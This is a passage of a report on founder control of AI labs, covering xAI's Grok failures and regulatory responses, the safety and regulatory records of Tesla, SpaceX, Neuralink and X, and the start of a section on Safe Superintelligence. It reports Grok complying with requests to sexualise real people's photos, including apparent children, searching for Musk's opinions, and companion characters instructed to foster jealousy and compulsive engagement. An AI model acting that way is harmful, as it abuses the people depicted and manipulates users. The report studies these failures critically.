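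The company again named nobody, but the evidence of Musk's involvement is somewhat stronger this time. In June he complained publicly that Grok was repeating "legacy media" and promised to work on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. The change that failed a few days later went in the direction he had asked for. Musk blamed the failure on Grok being too eager to please its users. None of this shows that he saw the new instructions or expected the result.

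Grok 4, released in July, the day after the antisemitic posts, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. xAI's explanation implies that nobody ordered these searches and that the model's reasoning led to them. The company changed the instructions within a week of the launch. This failure and the one in February, when an employee apparently tried to guess what would help Musk, suggest that a controlling founder can influence a product without giving orders.

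xAI corrected each of these failures within hours or days of the first public complaints, which is fast. But it had promised in May to review changes to the prompt, and the July instructions either went through that review or avoided it.

### The sexual companions

In July 2025 xAI also released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion character. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained the character's instructions from Grok's website for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation. The instructions told Ani to be extremely jealous, to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be "always a little horny". Instructions for other companions told them to create a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now", and to ask a question or tell a random story whenever the conversation stalled.

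The characters behaved as xAI had written them, whereas the antisemitic posts were a malfunction. xAI had begun preparing in the spring, when it asked employees who label Grok's output to sign a waiver accepting work with sexual and violent material. The change of direction therefore started a few weeks before Musk left his government job in May and returned to xAI's offices full time. Soon after his return, human resources sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit content. xAI had also told staff on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by the summer it had changed that rule.

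Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* cites staff accounts of a related programme, Project Rabbit, in which workers transcribed users' conversations, many of them explicit. One branch covered adult themes, and the other, "Fluffy", aimed to teach Grok to talk with children.

No report names the person who approved Ani, but Musk must have known what the character was like, since he alluded to its sexual side. xAI made no correction because it saw nothing to correct. Apple's App Store rated the Grok app as suitable for ages 12 and up that month.

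### The undressing scandal

By spring 2025, Grok could edit photos of real people. One person who worked on its image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that users often asked it to "undress" someone, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters offered little protection because they detected child abuse material mostly by matching it against a database of known images, which would not include newly edited photos.

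In December xAI nevertheless built the editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a request to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. By the end of the month, users were making enormous numbers of these images.

The best-known estimate, from the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The nonprofit classified a random sample of 20,000 images out of roughly 4.6 million and scaled up the results. The estimate of 23,000 implies that the sample contained about 100 images of children, which gives a sampling error of roughly 20% in either direction and a reasonable range of 18,000 to 28,000. Misjudging a person's age, or what counts as sexualised,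 could produce larger errors.

Two other counts suggest that the total has the right order of magnitude. Salvaggio (2026) cites an analysis that put the rate at about 6,700 images an hour. Over 11 days that comes to

6,700 × 24 × 11 ≈ 1.8 million.

The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images in the study showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women. The comparable share of images in the larger estimate is about 65%. None of these figures is a count of victims, because some images show invented adults and one person can appear in many.

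xAI's first reaction was silence. On 2 January Ars Technica, in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), found no acknowledgement from the company or from Musk. An "apology" that circulated widely was only text that Grok had generated when a user asked for it. According to Salvaggio, xAI then dismissed the reports with the phrase "legacy media lies", and X's safety team threatened to punish users who made illegal images.

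On 9 January xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Critics called this charging for abuse. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing, but only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". xAI promised the same for the separate Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app.

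Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The estimate of 23,000 also covers sexualised images of partly clothed children, so his statement does not contradict it. He said Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that the company immediately fixes any bug that lets users get around this. But his posts had appeared to encourage the undressing trend, and he celebrated Grok's rising usage while the criticism grew.

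### How much came from Musk

The evidence is strongest on Musk's priorities. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking. By their account, he was constantly at xAI's offices after May 2025, sometimes slept there, and repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings called "user active seconds", which measures how long people talk to Grok. Some of the sources were anonymous, but their account is consistent with the documents available, which are the waiver and the companions' instructions.

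Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, said he often showed her messages in which he told xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", which roughly means bolder and less concerned about causing offence. She also said he could stop the image abuse by himself. PBS reported that St. Clair is in a custody dispute with Musk and sued over explicit images of her, so she is not a neutral witness. But her second claim hardly depends on her credibility, because Musk controlled the lab and could have had the tool switched off on any day of the scandal.

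According to the OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), former employees have also accused xAI of weakening Grok's safety measures, reportedly with Musk's encouragement. The OECD text is an AI-written summary of press coverage, so it adds little to the interviews.

Fundraising may also explain the push for usage. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who once worked on responsible AI at Meta, told Siddiqui and colleagues that AI companies are trying to show that their user bases are growing. xAI depended mostly on outside capital and announced a $20 billion round in early January, during the scandal. A hired chief executive who needed the same investors might have made similar choices. Musk's fortune did not free the lab from that pressure, and his votes meant that nobody inside could overrule his response to it.

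xAI also had few people whose job was to object. Its AI safety team, which worked on dangers such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, sets this against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year, which works out at 28 million or more for each team member. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team was not mainly responsible for images. Other safety work rested with a small group of senior leaders, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, just as the editing tools came to X. Siddiqui and colleagues give no reasons for the departures. They do report that X's safety staff often could not tell which xAI team to contact with a concern.

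After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for an engineer who would build models to detect abuse and protect children.

#### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is now president of the Center for AI Safety, sued in California state court in June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. According to *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026), Kim says he warned the company's leaders that Grok could discriminate against people or spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his safety findings to them. If so, xAI fired him within weeks of adopting its safety framework.

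However, Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who has since left. He alleges that Ba opposed safety measures, put rapid progress first and retaliated against employees who disagreed. xAI and SpaceX had not responded publicly when Mullick wrote, and no court has ruled on Kim's claims. Any company can have a manager who silences critics. If Kim's account is accurate, it supports the critics' claim that warnings get lost at founder-controlled labs, but Musk may never have heard this warning.

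#### New Mexico's lawsuit

On 1 December 2026, New Mexico sued Musk personally, together with xAI, X, SpaceX and related companies. The state alleges that Grok generated dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, including real children, without their consent. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) reports the state's central allegation about decisions, which is that managers ignored warnings. The state says xAI's own staff, testers and users had told the company and Musk many times that Grok tended to make such images, sometimes without being asked.

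Proof that these warnings reached Musk before December 2025 would be the best evidence yet that he knowingly accepted the risk. But Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's press release does not date the warnings. A warning from July 2025 would matter much more than one from the middle of the scandal, when the problem was already widely known. For now these are allegations in a complaint, although they are consistent with what X's safety staff told reporters ten months earlier.

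The company had answered similar accusations a week before, when Virginia and Oregon sued. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argued that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", meant to win users for a lagging product. The lab, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and has no place on X or in Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). It said that "bad actors" had misused the image tool, that it had promptly tightened the protections, and that it suspends offenders' accounts and notifies the police. That explanation fits cases where users trick Grok with elaborate prompts better than it fits the scandal, in which ordinary requests often worked.

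### What made xAI change its mind

Governments and regulators in several countries responded to the image scandal, most of them in January 2026.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 January 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok | Both restored access by early February, after promises of better safeguards |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation into X | Still open, with no provisional finding |
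| 16 January | California's attorney general | Told xAI to stop making illegal images | xAI had announced its main restrictions two days earlier |
| 23 January | At least 30 US attorneys general | Asked xAI for a plan to prevent and remove the images | Oregon and New Mexico, which both signed, later sued |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation into Grok on X | No decision |
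| 23 November and 1 December | Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico | Sued under state law | Too recent for a ruling |

The order of events helps to show which pressures worked. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, according to its February update (Ofcom, 2026), and the limit to paying subscribers followed four days later. The wider restrictions of 14 January came within days of the two national blocks and the start of Ofcom's formal investigation. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) dates Malaysia's restriction to 12 January, the same day Ofcom announced its investigation. The cease-and-desist letter from California, the joint letter and the European investigation came too late to have caused the January changes, unless xAI acted because it expected them.

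Blocking was probably the most effective threat because it was immediate and required no proof of guilt. A block applied only in the country that imposed it, and X similarly promised to restrict Grok only where the images were illegal.

Ofcom's inquiry has moved slowly. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that in February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so it could pursue only X. Later that month it announced tests of Grok on X using its own accounts. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then it had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography behind age gates, which X fixed immediately when Ofcom raised it. The flaw was not directly related to Grok, but X's response suggests that it will correct a specific problem quickly when a regulator identifies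 it.

Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block the site. Such penalties could noticeably raise the share of the harm that the company bears. New Mexico's civil penalties are much smaller, at $5,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 100 images as 100 violations, the total would be $500,000, less than SpaceX's AI segment takes in every ten minutes at its third-quarter rate. The state also wants a court to order the companies to give up their profits from the images and to stop the practice, and either could cost them more. The city of Baltimore had already sued xAI in March (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'*).

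Customers and app stores did little to restrain xAI, and a founder who cared mainly about usage had reason to welcome the market's response to the scandal. Daily downloads of Grok in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same period of December. The app, once dozens of places behind ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps, climbed into the top ten, and Musk boasted about reaching first place in one country after another. No large business customer is publicly known to have demanded changes, although some may have complained in private.

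Outside pressure therefore partly substituted for an internal check, but it came late. The first restriction came about seven months after the widely seen post of June 2025, and by then Grok had made most of the estimated 3 million images. X's safety teams had warned managers before any regulator got involved, but they could not stop the launch, and the regulators who could punish it did not know about the warnings.

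European law was supposed to expose such risks earlier. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks of their own services. The European Commission, which was already investigating X on other grounds, is examining whether X did this properly for Grok. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, X will have to examine features like this one for regulators, and Musk will not be able to use his votes to exempt it.

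## How Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X have dealt with regulators

Governments have watched Grok for only a few years, but they have regulated some of Musk's other companies for much longer. Besides SpaceX and X, his companies include the electric carmaker Tesla and Neuralink, which makes brain implants. The four companies need outside approval before they can do some things. NASA, for example, decides whether its astronauts may fly in a SpaceX capsule. In other cases, the company itself decides whether a product is safe, and a regulator checks later. Nobody in the United States has to approve an AI model before its release, so it would be a bad sign for Musk's AI lab if his companies were careful mainly when they needed permission. The record only partly fits that pattern, because SpaceX has launched rockets without the required permission more than once.

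Musk's power over the four companies varies. He holds most of the votes at SpaceX, and he controlled X from the day he bought it in October 2022. Neuralink is private and does not publish how its votes are split. At Tesla, every share has one vote and Musk owns only about a fifth of them, so his influence there comes more from his reputation and a loyal board than from votes.

### Tesla

On 7 August 2018 Musk told his 22 million Twitter followers that he could take Tesla private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2018), charged him with fraud on 27 September, alleging that he had not discussed specific terms with any potential backer. He settled two days later without admitting wrongdoing. Musk and Tesla paid $20 million each, and he gave up the chairmanship for at least three years. Tesla had to add two independent directors and pre-approve any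 of his posts that might affect the share price.

Musk's settlement with the SEC was meant to create the internal check that critics of founder control say is missing, but it worked badly. In early 2019 the SEC told a court that Musk had posted a production forecast without approval and had never asked for approval of any post. The two sides then agreed on a list of subjects that needed approval. Musk later asked the courts to end the arrangement, and they refused. In 2023 a jury decided that he owed nothing to shareholders who had sued over the 2018 posts.

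#### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla could sell Autopilot without anyone's approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, started investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles.

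NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. The agency set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the others, a Tesla hit something or someone in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA could determine when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 crashes. In 59 of those, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 110 km/h to travel about 150 metres.

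NHTSA also tested similar systems from other carmakers and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot did little to check whether drivers were paying attention, yet placed few limits on how they used it. It switched its steering off when a driver tried to correct it, while the other systems paused and then resumed.

NHTSA's investigation is the best comparison of a Musk company with its competitors, because one agency examined all the products. It looked at more than crash counts, which make Tesla look worse because its cars report many crashes automatically, while most rivals rely on customer complaints. On the other hand, Tesla's published crash rates typically count only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and just 18% of police-recorded crashes involve airbags.

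NHTSA began meeting with Tesla about its concerns on 16 October 2023 (NHTSA, *Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024). Tesla filed a recall of about 2 million cars on 12 December, 57 days later. The remedy was a software update meant to keep drivers more attentive. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had the update (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026), a rate that few recalls requiring a garage visit reach.

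But it is less clear that the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy after 20 crashes in four months, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months*. The agency does not appear to have announced a result. An AI lab can also patch a model within days, and outsiders then have the same trouble finding out whether the patch helped.

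In a separate investigation, NHTSA has been examining since October 2024 whether Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system that also needs a driver's supervision, warns drivers when glare, fog or dust blinds its cameras. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reported that in March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to a stage it must complete before seeking a recall, and widened it to 3.2 million vehicles. One of the nine crashes under review was fatal.

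In July, NHTSA demanded that Tesla hand over all material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla had dropped radar in 2021 in favour of cameras alone. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Musk had insisted on this despite objections from some of Tesla's engineers. The document's title alone proves very little, but if the material confirms the Post's account, it would show that Musk personally overruled a safety objection. Nobody has published evidence of that kind about Grok.

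Tesla's newest car, the Cybercab, depends even more on self-certification. It is a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable federal standard and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, and one question in its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) is how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards did not apply.

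In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) was reportedly in use. Redactions in the federal records make it hard for the public to learn what happened.

#### The names, and the courts

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had also advertised that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the DMV ruled that the names were misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV decided not to suspend manufacturing, and said it would suspend sales only if Tesla did not stop using "Autopilot" within 60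 days.

Tesla complied, and the DMV closed the matter on 17 February 2026 without suspending either licence. Tesla had already sued to overturn the ruling, in a complaint dated 13 February. According to Carscoops (2026), Tesla had discontinued Autopilot altogether in the United States and Canada. The threat of a 30-day sales ban in one state therefore seems to have led Tesla to make changes within two months, after years of complaints had failed to do so.

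As part of its defence, Tesla argued that the DMV was too late to bring a case because it had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). The delay is real and let Tesla sell cars under these names for years, but it is a better argument for faster regulation than for Tesla's choice of names.

The largest penalty came from a jury. In 2019 a driver in Florida bent down to look for his phone, and his Model S went through an intersection at about 100 km/h with Autopilot on. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. Of this, $200 million was punitive, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. The other $43 million was Tesla's third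 of the victims' losses, which implies total losses of about

$43 million / 0.33 ≈ $130 million.

Tesla would therefore pay nearly twice the total harm. For this crash, the verdict raises *s*, the share of the harm that the company bears in the earlier formula, well above 1. But few crashes reach a jury, so the average *s* is much lower.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla's appeal is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has asked the appeals court to throw out the award, arguing that it is excessive and would force carmakers to adopt features not standard in the industry. Tesla also won an important case in October, when another appeals court ruled against a class action over the company's self-driving claims, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

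#### Evidence in Tesla's favour

NHTSA gave Tesla's Model 3 five stars in every crash-test category in 2018, and Tesla's other main models have also earned top ratings. Tesla then advertised the Model 3 as having the lowest probability of injury of any car the agency had tested, and NHTSA told it to stop because the ratings did not support that claim.

Investigators have also cleared Tesla or accepted its repairs. NHTSA closed an inquiry into Tesla's remote driving feature because the accidents were few and minor and Tesla had improved the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). It closed another inquiry, into a loss of power steering, after Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars (Quartz, 2026). When a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had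 overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Recall totals are weak evidence of a company's safety discipline. Tesla recalled nearly 3 million vehicles in August 2026 because their doors might be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*). A large recall can reflect a bad design, a company that is quick to admit faults, or a popular car. Competitors also release fixes that fail. According to CBT News, NHTSA is examining Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, because most of its violations around school buses came after a software update meant to prevent them.

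### SpaceX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses rocket launches to protect the public on the ground. On 9 December 2020 SpaceX launched a prototype of its Starship rocket from Texas, even though the FAA had refused its request to exceed the legal limit on risk to the public. The prototype exploded on landing without hurting anyone. The FAA stopped further tests until SpaceX had investigated the violation and reviewed its safety culture, but did not fine the company. The next prototype flew less than two months later.

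The FAA (2024) alleges that SpaceX twice made launch changes in 2023 without the agency's approval. In May, SpaceX asked to use a new launch control room and to drop a readiness check held two hours before liftoff. It did both on 18 June, before the FAA had agreed. In July it asked to use a new fuel depot, and it did so on 28 July, again without approval. The FAA proposed fines of $633,009 for these alleged violations. It had earlier proposed a $175,000 fine because, it said, SpaceX had not submitted data on possible collisions in orbit before a launch in August 2022 (FAA, 2023).

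*FAA seeks to fine SpaceX $633,000 over 2023 launch requirements* (The Star, 2024) reported that Musk called the 2024 fines "regulatory overreach" and said SpaceX would sue. He had a point about speed, since SpaceX launches several times a week and small changes to its procedures can wait a long time for approval. But the FAA had less than seven weeks to consider the first request and less than four to consider the second, which is not obviously an unreasonable delay. The fines were also too small to deter anyone, since together they came to less than 1% of the price of one launch, then almost $70 million.

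Boeing, which has no controlling founder, has faced larger penalties from the FAA than SpaceX has. The agency proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including some connected with a panel that blew off an airliner in flight and others for interfering with the independence of safety officials. Aircraft and rockets come under different rules, so the fines don't show which company is safer. The interference does show that a company without a controlling founder can put pressure on its own safety staff.

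SpaceX has a poor record on worker injuries. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously undisclosed injuries since 2014, including crushed limbs and amputations. The Starship site in Texas had 4.8 injuries per 100 workers in 2022, six times the average for space manufacturers, though that comparison is somewhat unfair because the site was partly a construction project. Safety inspectors had fined SpaceX only about $50,000 in a decade.

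SpaceX has also challenged the authority and fairness of regulators. After it fired engineers who had criticised Musk in an open letter, the federal labour board accused it of retaliation. SpaceX responded by arguing that the board was unconstitutional, in part because of limits on a president's power to remove its members, as Legal Dive explains. A federal appeals court sided with SpaceX in 2025.

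Musk's companies have their strongest complaint of unfair treatment in California. Members of the state's Coastal Commission criticised Musk's politics during a 2024 debate on whether SpaceX could launch more often from a base near Santa Barbara, and the commission then voted against the increase. SpaceX sued, alleging political bias. The two sides agreed in April 2026 to settle under sealed terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Settles Political Bias Suit Against California Agency* (2026), so the settlement doesn't show who was right.

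#### Falcon 9 and the astronauts

SpaceX's main rocket, Falcon 9, is one of the most reliable ever built. By the end of 2025 it had flown more than 550 times and had lost its main cargo in flight only twice, in 2015 and 2024. Another Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad in 2016.

NASA examined the Crew Dragon capsule for years before allowing astronauts to use it regularly. In April 2019 a capsule exploded during a ground test. SpaceX traced the fault to leaking propellant, changed the design and tested it again. NASA certified the system in November 2020. Through 2025, everyone who flew in a Crew Dragon came home alive.

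Boeing built a capsule, Starliner, for the same NASA programme. Its first test flight, in 2019, failed to reach the space station. In 2024 it carried two astronauts there, but several thrusters failed, and NASA brought the capsule back empty and the crew home in SpaceX's Crew Dragon. Boeing went through the same NASA approval process as SpaceX and did much worse, so that process alone does not explain SpaceX's success.

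### Neuralink

In early 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to let Neuralink test its implant in people. According to a 2023 Reuters investigation, the agency's concerns included the device's lithium battery, the chance that its tiny wires would move within the brain, and whether surgeons could remove it without damaging tissue. Neuralink worked on these problems, and the FDA approved a trial in May 2023. Musk had been predicting human trials since 2019, but the company waited for approval.

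Neuralink's first patient received an implant in January 2024. In May, the company disclosed that some of the wires had slipped out of place, and it adjusted its software to restore much of the lost performance. It planned to place the wires deeper in the next patient, and the FDA accepted the plan. By early 2026, about 20 people had the implant. The trial is a good example of a Musk company accepting a regulator's refusal, although the problem with the wires suggests that approval did not remove every risk the FDA had identified.

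In 2022 Reuters reported that Neuralink had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018 and that employees blamed pressure from Musk for rushed and botched experiments. The number of deaths does not prove a violation of animal welfare rules, since researchers often kill animals at the end of a study. Reuters also disclosed that the Agriculture Department's inspector general was investigating the company. But in 2023 the department told Congress that its own inspectors had found no violations except a 2019 incident that Neuralink had already reported.

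A memorandum by Democratic staff, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), estimated that Neuralink could face up to $1.59 million in penalties for alleged violations involving monkeys and pigs. Musk's political opponents calculated this figure while he was working for the Trump administration, and no agency had imposed the penalties. Neuralink did pay a small fine for breaking rules on transporting hazardous materials.

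### X

X's main American privacy case predates Musk's purchase of the company. In May 2022, Twitter paid $150 million for using phone numbers and email addresses collected for account security to target advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also ordered it to run a stricter privacy programme and submit to outside assessments. Facebook had paid $5 billion in a comparable case in 2019, so Twitter's fine was not unusually harsh.

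Musk's purchase of Twitter tested the company's FTC order almost at once. Several senior privacy and security officials resigned in November 2022. A few weeks later Musk told staff to give a group of outside writers full access to the company's systems, according to a 2024 letter from the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, to Congress. Long-serving security employees gave the writers more limited access instead, because they believed that following Musk's instruction would break the order. Under founder control these employees had no power over Musk, but their legal duty gave them a reason to refuse that did not depend on their own judgement.

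X complained that the FTC was harassing it. House Republicans sided with X, counting more than 350 demands for information in the first months after Musk's purchase and saying the agency had a political motive. X asked a federal court to end the FTC's order, and a judge refused in November 2023.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for selling blue check marks that made accounts look verified, keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and making it hard for researchers to get data. It was the first fine under the Digital Services Act. X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to overturn the decision, according to The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*. TikTok, which the Commission had also accused over its advertising records, avoided a fine on that point by making binding commitments.

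Brazil got a faster result. In 2024 its Supreme Court ordered X to suspend several accounts, and Musk said publicly that he would defy the order. The court blocked X nationwide and froze the assets of SpaceX's Starlink service. The government eventually seized $3.3 million from the two companies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk*. X then gave in, and the ban ended, The Jerusalem Post reported. SpaceX did not own X then, so the court was putting pressure on Musk through a separate company, which may have been unfair to SpaceX's other shareholders.

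### Does it matter who approves beforehand?

The table sets these episodes against the idea that Musk's companies behave better when someone has to approve first.

| Episode | Who had to approve first | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew Dragon | NASA | SpaceX fixed a dangerous fault before any crew flew | Yes |
| Neuralink's human trials | FDA | Neuralink accepted a refusal and changed its plans | Yes |
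| Autopilot | Nobody | Recall after years of avoidable crashes | Yes |
| Tesla's names and advertising | Nobody | Misleading until a sales ban was close | Yes |
| X's check marks, advertising records and data access | Nobody | Fine, now under appeal | Yes |
| SpaceX's injured workers | Nobody | High injury rates | Yes |
| Starship test in 2020 | FAA | SpaceX launched after a refusal | No |
| Launches in June and July 2023 | FAA | SpaceX allegedly launched before approval came | No |
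| Musk's posts about Tesla | Tesla's own lawyers | Musk did not ask | No |
| Protection of people in Tesla's cars | Nobody | Excellent crash-test results | No |
| Falcon 9's cargo flights | FAA, for public safety only | Very reliable | Partly |
| Neuralink's animal experiments | The company's own review committee | Staff complaints, but inspectors found little | Unclear |

A requirement to ask first seems to work when the company cannot go ahead without the approver's help, as in the episodes that fit badly. NASA could refuse to fly its astronauts, and Neuralink could not have found surgeons and a hospital for an illegal operation. When the company can go ahead and the penalty is small, Musk's companies have sometimes treated the requirement as optional. SpaceX had its own rocket and launch site in Texas, and Musk could post from his own phone.

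The formula for when a lab waits explains some of the other cases. If a Falcon 9 explodes, SpaceX loses the rocket and perhaps its customers, so *s* is high and the company has a strong reason to be careful. Tesla has a similar reason to protect the people in its cars, because buyers want to survive a crash and good safety ratings help sell cars. When the risk falls on someone living near a launch site, a pedestrian or a low-paid worker, the company bears a much smaller share of the harm. That would explain why SpaceX can be among the best in the world at preventing rocket explosions and still have a poor record on injuries.

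Companies also look better under prior approval because their failures happen out of public view. The public learned of the FDA's refusal only because employees talked to reporters, while a similar defect in Autopilot would have shown up on the road. Prior approval may therefore catch mistakes without making a company more careful, though catching them still greatly benefits the people it protects.

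The count of fits and misfits in the table is weak evidence, since these are famous episodes and not a random sample. Agencies also learn more about products they inspect closely, and several of the cases rest on allegations.

### What carries over to an AI lab

The same person controls SpaceXAI, and some of his habits will probably carry over. His companies have often complied with a specific order while fighting it in court, as Tesla did over "Autopilot". They have responded quickly to the threat of a sales ban or to a national block, and slowly to complaints. Judging by the launches of 2023, Grok's safety report might sometimes come late even if a law required it by release day. Grok 4.5's model card came six days after the model, but one late document is weak evidence, and other labs have published late too.

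The laws differ too much for a detailed prediction to be reliable. California's law requires a report but not approval. Even if approval became compulsory, SpaceXAI could release a model without anyone's help because it has its own computers and social network. In that respect, releasing a model is more like Musk posting on X than like SpaceX flying Crew Dragon. A large customer could still refuse to use Grok until it passed certain tests, as NASA did with Crew Dragon, but this would mainly protect the customer.

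Financial penalties will have to be much larger to influence the lab. As of August 2026, SpaceX had set aside $354 million for probable losses in lawsuits, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That is about 2% of what its AI segment spent on equipment the following quarter.

Musk's record is also not enough to determine how much of this behaviour comes from founder control. That would require comparing similar companies under the same regulators, some with a controlling founder and some without, and only parts of that comparison exist. Tesla did worse than other carmakers at keeping drivers attentive, SpaceX did better than Boeing at carrying astronauts, and Waymo has had trouble with a safety fix, as Tesla has. Nor does the companies' conduct vary consistently with Musk's voting power or how much of his own money he put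 in. The long dispute over driver assistance was at Tesla, where his voting power is weakest, while SpaceX, where he has most of the votes, produced both the safe capsule and the unauthorised launch. He supplied most of Neuralink's early capital and a large part of the price of Twitter, yet Neuralink waited for the FDA and X defied a court.

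## Safe Superintelligence: two years without a product

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. SSI is the clearest attempt by a founder to use control of a lab to keep it cautious, although outsiders have very little evidence to judge it by.

### The founding promise

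In their founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, SSI's three founders announced a "straight-shot" lab that would build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and sell nothing on the way. They promised that their business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

SSI planned to advance its AI's abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but it did not explain how it would measure whether safety was ahead, or what it would do if safety fell behind. An outsider could therefore tell if SSI sold a product early, but could hardly ever show that it had broken its promise about safety.

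Unlike early OpenAI, SSI is a business with shareholders who will eventually want a return. Fortune (2024) called it a commercial enterprise when it launched. The founders wrote that their investors were aligned with the goal, a claim that becomes harder to make as a lab ages.

### Who can decide

SSI's founding statement and later announcements do not disclose who owns the shares, how many votes each share carries or who sits on the board. SSI has no listed shares, so it does not have to publish an ownership table as SpaceX did. The evidence that Sutskever controls the lab is indirect, and the best of it comes from Meta's attempt to buy SSI in 2025.

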